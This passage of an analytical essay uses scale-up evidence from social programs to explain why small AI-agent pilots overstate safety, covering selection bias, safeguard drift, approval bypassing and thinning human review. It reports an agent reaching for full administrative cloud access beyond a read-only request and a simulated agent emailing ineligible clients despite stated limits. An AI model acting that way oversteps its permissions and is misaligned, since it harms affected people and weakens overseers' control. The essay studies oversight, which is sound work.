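Sample sizes in an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), also titled *RCTs to Scale*, help explain why. The typical group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. A trial with 484 people can reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, the estimate from such a trial will be statistically significant only when chance inflates it to about 4.4. DellaVigna and Linos also estimated, with wide uncertainty, that a trial without significant results had only a one in ten chance of being published. Journal readers therefore saw mostly trials with inflated estimates. When they asked people to forecast the nudge units' average effect, the median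 forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. The median among practitioners, who also see unpublished results, was 1.95 points.

The two sets of trials tested different nudges, so comparing them doesn't measure what share of a nudge's effect is retained at scale. DellaVigna and Linos also acknowledge that selective publication may sometimes favour ideas that really are better.

The problem is worse for AI pilots. A small nudge trial needs luck to produce an impressive result, but a small safety pilot will usually record no harm even if the agent occasionally does harm. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 actions, on average, has about a 90% chance of completing 100 actions without doing any. If organisations mostly publicise the pilots that went well, reading about ten small pilots that recorded no harm tells someone very little about rare harms.

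### Easy tasks, willing teams and well-run sites

A longer pilot makes a misleading result from luck less likely, but it doesn't help if the pilot's tasks are unrepresentative. Suppose 80% of an organisation's tasks are easy, and the agent does harm on them once in 100,000 actions. On the other 20%, it does harm once in 200. The organisation pilots the agent on 30,000 easy actions and quite likely sees no harm. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one harm in 10,000 actions, which is 20 a month if the agent takes 200,000 actions a month. In wide deployment, there are about 200 harms a month, nearly all from the hard tasks. Piloting the agent on ten times as many easy tasks would only have made the organisation more confident in the wrong figure. The same problem arises if the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test.

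Even honest researchers can end up running a pilot on unrepresentative participants. In a theoretical model, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues show that researchers have two reasons to pick participants who will benefit more than most. Journals and governments reward large effects, and people who expect to benefit are cheaper to recruit. The second reason applies even to a researcher who doesn't care about impressive results. Some evidence for it comes from medicine, where trials of treatments for type 2 diabetes recruit more easily than trials of ways to prevent the disease.

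AI pilots face similar pressures. It is easier to recruit teams that volunteer and to use records that are already tidy. Caution narrows the selection further. Anthropic steered its browser agent's first testers away from sensitive setups, which was responsible but meant the pilot provided less evidence about the settings where mistakes would matter most.

A treatment that helps a selected group may do much less for a wider population, as trials of iron-fortified salt show. According to Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, early studies found that the salt reduced anaemia, but those studies had sought out adolescent women. Banerjee, Barnhardt and Duflo (2018), in *Can Iron-Fortified Salt Control Anemia?*, then tested it on the general population in rural Bihar, India. Relatively few people used it, and it did little for most of those who did. Adolescents, who had responded well in earlier studies,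 improved slightly, so the early findings may have been correct for the people studied.

Selection can also hide a danger. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large trials in the 1990s of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on the main artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The operation was relatively effective in these trials, and its use nearly doubled. Other researchers later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. The safety of the same operation depended on who performed it and where, and something similar could happen with an AI agent.

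Running the pilot at several sites helps less if the same forces select all of them. Allcott studied Opower's program, which sends households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The first ten trials covered 508,000 households around the United States. Predictions based on those trials overstated the average energy saving at the next 101 sites by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is large for a program that the press credited with savings of around 2%. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas tended to join early, and their customers responded more. Many companies also began with their heaviest users, who had more to save. It is sensible to start where a program does the most good, and Allcott doesn't criticise the companies for doing so.

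Researchers can't always tell from records which sites are alike. A program in northern Bangladesh lent poor households about $12 so that one member could travel to find work during the hungry season before the harvest. In pilots, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points. The program then grew to cover about 150,000 households a year. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) found that in 2018 the program raised the share by 12 points in the original districts but had no detectable effect in the neighbouring districts added later, although households in both had similar incomes, education and histories of migration.

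Explanations for the smaller effect in the original districts differ. The World Bank's *Implementing successful small interventions at a large scale is hard* attributes it partly to looser eligibility rules, which let in many households that lacked something other than credit. But Mitchell and colleagues found that changes in the households' measured characteristics explained little of the drop. They mainly blame the loan officers, whose jobs depended on making enough loans and who seem to have concentrated on people already planning to leave. Their evidence is indirect, since it relies on which households remembered an offer. In the program's routine records, 2018 looked as successful as 2008, because about 41% of eligible households migrated with a loan in both years. Only the comparison with a control group showed that many of them would have gone anyway.

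Selection can also make a pilot look worse. An organisation that gives an agent its hardest cases first will overestimate the harm rate. This is less common because organisations are cautious and want to limit costs.

### Pilots as a search for obvious faults

Many people who run pilots would reply that they wanted to check the agent for obvious faults before more people relied on it, and that they never meant to measure a harm rate of one in 1,000.

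This is a good use of a pilot, and a small pilot is enough. If an agent does harm in one of every 50 actions on average, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that it will do harm at least once in 300 actions. Staff also learn what its mistakes look like, which they couldn't learn from a rate alone. For some work, this kind of search may be all that an organisation needs. If the worst an agent can do is misfile meeting notes that are easy to find again, 300 actions without harm are a reasonable basis for using it more widely on similar notes.

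The pilot's 300 actions are a poor basis for letting the AI delete customer records. They indicate that the harm rate is probably below one in 100 on work like the pilot's, but an organisation that deletes thousands of records a month needs evidence of a much lower rate.

Other evidence can add to what a small pilot shows. In the example above, 1,000 actions without harm would raise an organisation's confidence to 96% if earlier tests had already made it 90% confident that it had the safe agent rather than the one that does harm once in 1,000 actions. But most of that confidence comes from the earlier tests, so it is justified only if those tests resembled the deployment.

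*A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations*, by Innovations for Poverty Action, advises teams to document how their participants differ from the people a program will eventually serve. An AI pilot team could do the same by reporting, for example, that an agent made no wrongful refunds in 3,000 unrelated requests for less than $50 at two offices that had volunteered. That result would be evidence of a harm rate below about one in 1,000 for small refunds in similar offices, but it would provide little evidence about large refunds or offices reluctant to take part.

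## Fidelity to the safeguards that were tested

Even a long pilot on representative work shows only how safe an agent is with the safeguards used during the pilot. An organisation that relies on its pilot's results is therefore also relying on many people to keep doing what the pilot team did.

### Fidelity, core components and drift

Researchers usually divide fidelity, or closeness to the tested program, into four parts. In a parenting course, adherence is whether the leader covers the planned material, and dose is how much of the course parents receive. Quality of delivery is how skilfully the leader teaches, and responsiveness is how much the parents take part, for example by practising at home.

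A program can maintain fidelity in one respect and lose it in another. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues give the example of home visits under Head Start, a US program for young children from poor families. In the original study, the visits improved several outcomes for children and parents. When the program grew, visits to at-risk families involved more distractions and less time on activities with the child, which a count of visits would not have shown.

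A program's core components are the parts it needs to have its effect. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues call these parts "non-negotiables" and advise listing them before scaling up, to limit program drift. Drift is the gradual, unplanned departure from what the researchers tested. They also predict that staff will keep to a program more closely if they understand why it works. This advice comes from a theoretical model and a handful of examples, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much each factor matters in practice.

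### Smaller classes in Tennessee

In the late 1980s, Tennessee ran a randomised trial called STAR, which assigned children in their first years of school to classes of either 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. The children in the smaller classes learned more. Tennessee then gave its poorest districts money for smaller classes in the same grades, through a programme called Project Challenge. According to Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, who draw on research by von Hippel and Wagner, the districts did not use the money to make classes smaller. The average class went from 26 children to 25, and test scores did not improve.

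Project Challenge is not evidence against small classes, because hardly any children were placed in one. Someone who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the STAR program had lost all its effect at scale. It is easy to make a similar mistake with an AI agent by treating a budget for reviewers as strong evidence that someone is reviewing the agent's actions.

### Identical contracts in Kenya

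Anyone could have found the problem by counting the children in a Tennessee classroom. A program can also lose its effect when all such counts look right, as seems to have happened in Kenya.

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for schools to hire extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers improve learning at low cost, probably in part because teachers whose contracts might not be renewed have more reason to work hard. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could get the same result.

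The researchers sorted 192 state primary schools with many pupils per teacher, from all eight provinces, into matched groups of three. One school in each group, chosen at random, got no contract teacher. Another got one through the Ministry of Education, and the third got one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. Both programs used the same contracts, timing and instructions, and required each school to hire a qualified teacher for second or third grade and split the class. After 17 months, the researchers tested pupils in English and maths.

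Pupils in the World Vision schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools without a contract teacher. The gain in the ministry schools was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Both programs would have passed a checklist inspection. Of the World Vision schools, 86% hired a teacher at some point, compared with 88% of the ministry schools. Nearly all of those teachers spent at least some time in the right grade, and neither program reduced class sizes by much. World Vision schools kept the post filled somewhat longer, for an average of 13.0 months compared with 11.6. But *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, found that such differences explained none of the gap in results.

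Their explanation is that the two groups of teachers understood the same contract differently. Four months into the experiment, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and organised a national strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement didn't cover the teachers in the experiment, but 38% of those hired through the ministry felt that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those hired through World Vision. Pupils of teachers who felt this way improved less. A fixed-term contract gives little incentive to a teacher who expects a permanent job regardless of performance. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap to this political backlash.

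The ministry also ran its program less well. Its teachers' pay arrived three months late on average, compared with two months for World Vision's teachers, and fewer of its schools received a monitoring visit. *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, includes lower teacher attendance among the likely causes (63% of ministry teachers were present, compared with 73% of World Vision's), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

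The main result is less secure than it looks, because the gap between World Vision and the ministry appears only after the researchers adjust for test scores before the experiment, which happened to be higher in the ministry schools. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 for World Vision and 0.12 for the ministry, neither statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable, since the researchers checked the random assignment and found no sign of tampering. The explanation has weaker support than the result, because it rests on correlations among 111 teachers whom the researchers interviewed afterwards.

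The experiment also varied the program. In half of the schools with a contract teacher, the school's management committee, which included parents, received training in how to oversee the teacher. A quarter of the teachers earned nearly twice as much as the rest. Schools with both the training and the higher salary had the largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations. That figure is uncertain because only 16 schools had both, but it suggests that trained committees may have been a core component. The government left the training out of its national program, which it had launched before the experiment produced any results.

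Approval of an agent's actions could fail the way the ministry's contracts seem to have failed. Reviewers have to believe they are allowed to refuse. If managers complain about every delay, reviewers stop using the refuse button even though it is still on the screen.

### The program around an agent

For an AI agent, the program that a pilot tests includes the agent's permissions, the points at which it needs approval, and its instructions. It also includes the escalation route, by which staff pass a doubtful case to somebody senior, and the right of staff to stop the agent. An organisation can keep all of these in its documents while losing them in practice:

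| Part of the program | Compliance on paper | Fidelity to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An access policy exists | The agent's account cannot reach records outside its task |
| Approval points | Every refund has an approver's name beside it | The approver read the request and the customer's record first |
| Instructions | The agent has a written description of its job | The description sets the same limits as in the pilot |
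| Escalation route | The handbook gives a contact | Somebody answers in time and has the authority to decide |
| Right to stop the agent | The policy grants it to all staff | The people on shift know how to stop it and don't expect trouble for doing so |

These parts affect the harm rate in different ways. Narrow permissions and clear instructions mainly lower the attempt rate, *p*. Approval points determine coverage, *r*. The escalation route can affect the catch rate, *c*, because an unsure reviewer with nobody to ask may approve anyway.

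An incident at Anthropic, which was not part of a pilot, shows why permissions matter. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. If Claude had been able to grant only billing access, the attempt would have been harmless even without the check.

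### How users change approval settings

Anthropic described that incident in a post about Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code can ask for approval before it runs a command, but users can write rules that allow some commands to run without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

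Most of these rules seem to be very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so an agent that may run Python without asking can also delete files or send data without asking. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the total suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

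In the invented pilot, a person reviewed every action and caught 90% of harmful attempts, so 10% got through. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of sessions bypass review and harmful attempts are spread evenly across sessions, *r* falls to 75% and *rc* to 67.5%. The share getting through rises to 32.5%, more than three times the pilot's rate, even though reviewers are just as careful in the sessions they still review.

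The real effect could be smaller. Some users probably bypass the checks on test machines, where a mistake does little harm. The users are also mostly programmers who choose their own settings, so an organisation that locks the settings for its staff may see much less drift. Anthropic published the figures to promote an automated check that replaces the prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly the prompts were working. Still, the figures come from actual settings, and they show that many users had largely switched off a safeguard the product still officially had.

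### Instructions that nobody carries over

A safeguard can also disappear because nobody copies it from the pilot to the new office. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's instructions leave out the limits of its task.

The experiment simulated an asset management firm in Hong Kong with 38 staff, no security team and a compliance consultant for two days a month. The agent, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had to email clients their quarterly results and could search 415 invented contact records. The emails could go only to current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing, and 14 of the contacts qualified. The agent's instructions stated these limits in one sentence in 15 runs, and in another 15 they described its job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. In every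 run, a simulated manager sent up to six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but none of the messages gave permission to ignore the limits.

The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of the 15 runs with the limits stated and in 13 of the 15 without them. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people, at least 206 of whom were ineligible. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the runs with stated limits, but that figure comes from a milder test with three messages. The agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 30 runs, so leaving out the sentence that stated the limits mainly affected whether it emailed them.

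Human approval of each email might not have helped. Every email was well written and had the right figures, and the only fault was who received it. A reviewer who saw the emails one at a time, without the recipients' consent records, would have checked every email and caught almost none of the errors.

The agent also broke different rules depending on the records. With one set, it ignored the rule about professional investors but followed the rule about consent. With another, where ignoring the investor rule would have added few names, it ignored the consent rule in all 15 runs. So two offices could give the same agent the same instructions and find that it breaks different rules.

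Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice, not model capability, determines whether an agent complies. The experiment is good evidence that practice matters, but it can't show that capability matters less, because it hardly varied the model. Only two runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o, both with the vague instructions and both cut short by a limit on steps. Voroshilov also invented the firm, its records and the manager's messages, alone judged what counted as a violation, and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

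The result is still relevant to pilots. A pilot team has to define the task precisely to test it, so the team will probably write down the limits. A manager who sets up the same agent in another office may describe the job in a sentence, as the vague instructions did.

### Support for the people who use a safeguard

Staff can also ignore a working safeguard. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then proceed anyway. AI Consult reverses the usual arrangement for AI agents, in which a person checks the AI's work, but it still depends on someone acting on a warning.

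*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. In the first month, clinicians with the tool had initial training but little follow-up. At the start, they left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic staff to help their colleagues, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

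Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the next seven weeks they made 12.7% fewer. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%, although the reduction in errors in choosing tests shrank slightly.

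Support was probably part of the reason, but the study can't isolate its effect. Penda also made the software faster and improved the alerts during the first month, and clinicians had more practice with the tool by the second period. The estimates for treatment errors are imprecise, so the true improvement between the two periods could be small. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped write it.

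*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool at Penda. The trial began four days after that study ended and added no incentives or enforcement. The researchers followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 72% of cases.

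The two studies do not establish that the benefit vanished because the support did, since they measured different outcomes. The first study counted errors in records, while the trial counted patients who did not recover or who came to harm. These outcomes were so rare that the trial could reliably detect only a very large change in their rate, of about half. The quality of diagnoses and treatment plans in the records improved in the trial too. The studies are better evidence for the narrower claim that clinicians often disregard sound warnings when nobody follows up.

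### When a change improves a safeguard

In *The dynamic sustainability framework*, Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013) dispute the assumption that departures from a tested program usually reduce its benefit. They argue that health care changes constantly, so an intervention should keep changing with it, and that people who expect every departure from the manual to do harm miss chances to improve care. On this view, a program is never finished, and researchers have tested only an early version.

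Penda's experience supports them. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that, with encouragement from Penda, use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. More than half of visits still had no check. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. It also made the red alerts more lenient about gaps in a patient's history, because clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. Strict fidelity to the first version would have preserved a safeguard that many visits never received.

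Trial and error can improve a treatment, but it tends to remove safeguards against rare harm, even when they work. A clinic that changes a treatment can often see whether patients do better. Someone who switches off an approval step saves time every day and will usually see nothing go wrong. Suppose a worker reviews 400 requests a month, and one in 1,000 would do harm. If the worker stops reviewing them, there is a 67% chance that the first month passes without harm. Most people who try this will conclude that the approvals were pointless, and they may tell their colleagues.

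A better test is to ask what has to happen for the safeguard to stop a harmful action. The action has to reach a reviewer, the reviewer needs enough information and time to recognise the harm, and a refusal has to take effect before the damage is done. A change that preserves all three conditions is an adaptation, but one that breaks any of them removes a core component, even if it looks like a minor change of settings.

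Letting an agent read files in its own project folder without asking is usually an adaptation, since reading changes nothing, as long as the agent can't send the contents elsewhere. Letting it run any Python program without asking removes a core component, because it can then take almost any harmful action without review. Replacing approvals with a daily summary is fine for filing notes, which staff can move back, but useless for payments that nobody can recover. Raising the limit for unreviewed refunds from $50 to $200 is harder to classify. It deliberately reduces the share of refunds that are reviewed, which may be sensible if the organisation knows how many wrongful refunds fall between those amounts and can afford them.

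Even replacing the human reviewer can be an adaptation. In a company experiment, Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers stopped 13.6%. While the check is on, it also suspends users' broadest rules, such as those that allow any Python command, so that these commands are still reviewed. This looks like an attempt to preserve a core component while changing almost everything around it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

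An organisation can find the core components of some safeguards by experiment, which is much cheaper with an agent than with a school program. Voroshilov added four controls to the simulated firm: limits that the agent saw at every step, a search tool that refused to return ineligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. With all four, the agent emailed nobody ineligible in 15 runs. Without the search restriction, it looked for ineligible contacts in 11 of 15 runs but emailed none of them. With only the log and the email check, it tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check stopped every attempt. In two of those runs the agent reached no clients, so the remaining controls prevented harm but sometimes also kept the agent from doing its job.

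Voroshilov overstates the results in concluding that each control is sufficient on its own. According to the paper, the log changed nothing, and there were still 4 violations in 15 runs when the instructions stated the limits once. The results do suggest that this firm could safely drop the search restriction if it kept the final check. But while a simulation can establish that a check blocks an email, it can't establish how well the parts of a safeguard that depend on people would work, such as whether a supervisor in a new office will back a clerk who refuses to override the check.

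## Staffing dilution and the share of actions a person sees

A supervisor who backs every refusal can't help with actions that nobody has time to look at. When an organisation deploys an agent widely, the number of actions can grow a hundredfold within weeks, but hiring and training reviewers takes much longer.

Staffing dilution is a fall in the number, skill or preparation of staff relative to the work as a program grows. If an organisation has fewer reviewers per action, either some actions go unseen, which lowers coverage, *r*, or reviewers hurry through all of them, which lowers the catch rate, *c*. If new reviewers know the work less well, they may approve a payment that an experienced clerk would have found odd, so *c* falls even when they have enough time. Cutting training and support also lowers *c*, because reviewers don't learn the agent's usual mistakes and have nobody to ask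 about a doubtful case.

The pilots that lost much of their effect when ordinary staff replaced experts usually changed in several of these ways at once. California's class-size program makes it easier to separate the effects of skill and preparation from those of other changes.

### California's new teachers

In 1996 California began paying schools to cut classes in kindergarten through third grade from about 30 children to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. The program created 25,000 teaching posts in its first two years. Schools filled many of them with people who had never taught or lacked full certification, which usually meant they had not completed a teacher-preparation program. Experienced teachers also moved, some from poor parts of Los Angeles to new posts in richer areas.

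*Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) compared grades and years within the same schools to separate the effect of smaller classes from the effect of less experienced teachers. Ten fewer children in a class raised average scores by about 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher lowered scores by 0.10 and 0.07, compared with having a teacher with at least two years' experience. A child who moved into a smaller class with a first-year teacher therefore gained roughly nothing.

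Most children did not get a beginner, so the average loss was much smaller. Jepsen and Rivkin combined their estimates with the actual changes in classes and staff since 1995:

| Schools | Maths gain from smaller classes alone | Gain after staffing changes | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by 1997 | 0.126 | 0.116 | 8% |
| High-poverty, mostly Black or Hispanic, by 1997 | 0.114 | 0.099 | 13% |
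| All, by 2001 | 0.172 | 0.167 | 3% |
| High-poverty, mostly Black or Hispanic, by 2001 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 4% |

These figures don't support the claim, often made about California, that dilution ruined a good program. An earlier working paper by Jepsen and Rivkin, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, concluded that worse teaching partly, or in some cases fully, offset the benefit in schools with mostly Black pupils, but their later estimates show a smaller offset. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues mention California's inexperienced teachers when noting that its gains were much smaller than those in Tennessee's STAR trial. Dilution can explain little of that gap, because Jepsen and Rivkin's estimates of the benefit of smaller classes were already lower than Tennessee's before they subtracted anything for the new teachers.

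The loss also faded. Most of a beginner's disadvantage in maths was gone by the second year, and by 2001 the share of new teachers was close to its level before the program. The share without full certification stayed high, but lacking certification mattered less than inexperience. The true loss may be somewhat larger than the table shows, since experience and certification explain little of the difference in quality between teachers. Jepsen and Rivkin looked for a hidden decline by checking whether teachers hired in large waves did worse than those hired in small ones, and found no clear pattern.

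There are two reasons to expect dilution to do more damage to the review of an agent's actions than it did to teaching in California. First, California paid for a fixed ratio of children to teachers, so only the teachers' skill and preparation could decline. The ratio of actions to reviewers usually isn't fixed, so reviewers may also see a smaller share of the actions. Second, if review had been stopping 90% of harmful attempts, an 8% loss of effect like California's would lower that to about 83%, which would raise the harm that gets through by about 70%.

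### Why good reviewers become scarce

A pilot needs one or two people who understand both the work and the agent, and most organisations already employ them, but wide deployment may need twenty. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe this as an upward-sloping supply of staff quality, meaning that the more good people a program needs, the more it has to pay for each. California mostly paid about the same and accepted less experienced teachers, rather than paying more to maintain quality. Starting salaries for teachers did not outpace what young women with degrees could earn in other jobs.

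Hiring one more good reviewer can cost well over that person's wage. Suppose an organisation employs ten reviewers at $30 an hour and can attract an eleventh only by offering $31. If it has to pay everyone the same, the eleventh costs $31 plus a $1 rise for each of the other ten, or $41 an hour. The economist Larry Summers noted more generally that large programs run into "diminishing returns and higher prices", so small trials overstate what a dollar will buy.

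Some unit costs fall as a program grows. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues mention a US program for improving behaviour in schools that became cheaper per school once states had their own trainers and coaches. An organisation with twenty reviewers can likewise afford a training course and a specialist to answer questions, which would be hard to justify for two reviewers. It may not spend the money that way, because the savings from an agent look larger without those costs.

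### A month of review

In an invented example, an agent performs 2,000 actions a month during the pilot. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 33 hours, which one person can fit around other duties. If the deployed agent performs 200,000 actions a month, the same review takes 3,333 hours. A full-time reviewer who spends all 155 working hours a month on this can review 9,300 actions, so the organisation needs between 21 and 22 full-time reviewers.

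Suppose the organisation hires six reviewers. Together they have 930 hours, 28 times what the pilot used, but the work has grown a hundredfold. They can spend a full minute on 28% of the actions or 17 seconds on every action. The organisation may still reasonably feel that it has invested heavily in oversight.

If the agent still attempts harm in 0.5% of its actions, it makes 1,000 harmful attempts a month. Reviewing every action with a 90% catch rate would let 100 through. If the six reviewers instead spend a full minute on each of a random 28% of actions, *r* is 28%, *rc* is 25%, and about 750 get through. Skimming every action for 17 seconds keeps *r* at 100% and works better if it catches more than a quarter of harmful attempts. Whether it does depends on the kind of work. A reviewer can spot a $50,000 refund for a $50 order at a glance, but has to open the customer's record to spot a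 refund to the wrong customer.

The organisation could hire all 22 people and still miss more harmful actions because most of the staff would be inexperienced. If two of them catch 90% of harmful actions and the 20 newcomers catch 70%, the average is 72%, and 280 harmful actions a month get through instead of 100. California's experience suggests this part of the loss might shrink as newcomers learn, provided they stay in the job and the agent's mistakes don't change too quickly.

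### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use contains some of the best public evidence on whether people keep reviewing an agent's actions. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to have some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Like the 73% for all tool calls, both figures are probably too high. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. If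 complex tasks produce most of the harmful attempts, the 67% figure is more relevant.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correcting, so the attempt rate, *p*, could have fallen while people watched as closely as before. But people may also have been watching less, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

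Anthropic itself thinks people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does from a user's request until it stops. In Anthropic's view, beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and it warns against rules that require approval of every action.

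The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for this, though it is plausible for programmers, who can test code before they release it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. A beginner can refuse an action at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the increase may come from users interrupting actions they would otherwise have refused. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The reasons for interrupting were mostly not about harm. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

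To check whether automatic approval has reduced oversight or only changed its form, an organisation could collect the cases where the agent did or nearly did damage. It could then compare the share that people stopped before the action took effect, with and without automatic approval. If the shares are similar on similar tasks, only the form of oversight has changed. If people using automatic approval stop a much smaller share, coverage has fallen, however often they interrupt. Assigning the default setting at random would make the comparison fairer, since people who switch the prompts off differ from those who keep them. Later interruptions should be counted separately, because interrupting an agent after it has emailed a customer may prevent a second email but not the first.

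Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can help people catch some mistakes the agent is unsure about, but not ones it makes confidently, such as misreading a date.

### How much deployed agents rely on human checking

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agent, 74% relied on people to check its outputs. Some teams let the agent only recommend actions, which an engineer then carried out. Many began with internal users because mistakes did less harm there and colleagues could catch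 them.

So human checking was a normal part of these systems, and in many it was the main kind of check. The exact percentages are less certain than this pattern. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They collected the data between April and November 2025, and such figures can go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's data, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

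At high volume, even frequent checks leave reviewers with a lot to do. Checking the hypothetical agent once every ten actions means 20,000 checks a month, which take 333 hours at a minute each. Two reviewers could nearly manage this, but they would have only a minute per check to understand ten actions, some of which may already have taken effect.

The reasons for adopting agents make generous staffing less likely. In the survey, 80% of practitioners wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spent on tasks. Pan and colleagues add that an agent's speed matters most where staff are short. An organisation that deploys an agent because it is short of clerks will have trouble finding 22 people to check the agent's work.

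Open-source software shows what happens when output outgrows review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Another person still formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those changes, and to 36% on changes written with AI. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submit in bulk with automated tools, down from about half in early 2024.

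Nearly three times as much code with less than half as many comments per line works out to roughly the same number of comments per contributor as before, or slightly more. This is about what we would expect if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over more work. The calculation is rough because it mixes a median with pooled averages, and fewer comments per line could also mean better code. Still, an organisation that recorded only whether somebody had reviewed each ordinary change would have missed the drop in comments per line. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar complaint about companies that report how much code passes a human approval step, since the volume doesn't show how closely anyone read the code or whether the step changed any decision.

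Bodkin and colleagues write that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can explain a piece, work that depends on it stops until somebody can. No laboratory has tried this yet. Their claim about the literature is a little too strong if it covers how to choose which cases to send to a person, because researchers have studied that question for years, sometimes with limits on each reviewer's workload. There seems to be theory about dividing a fixed amount of human attention, but hardly any measurement of how well people review agents' actions as the volume grows.

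### Reviewing only the risky actions

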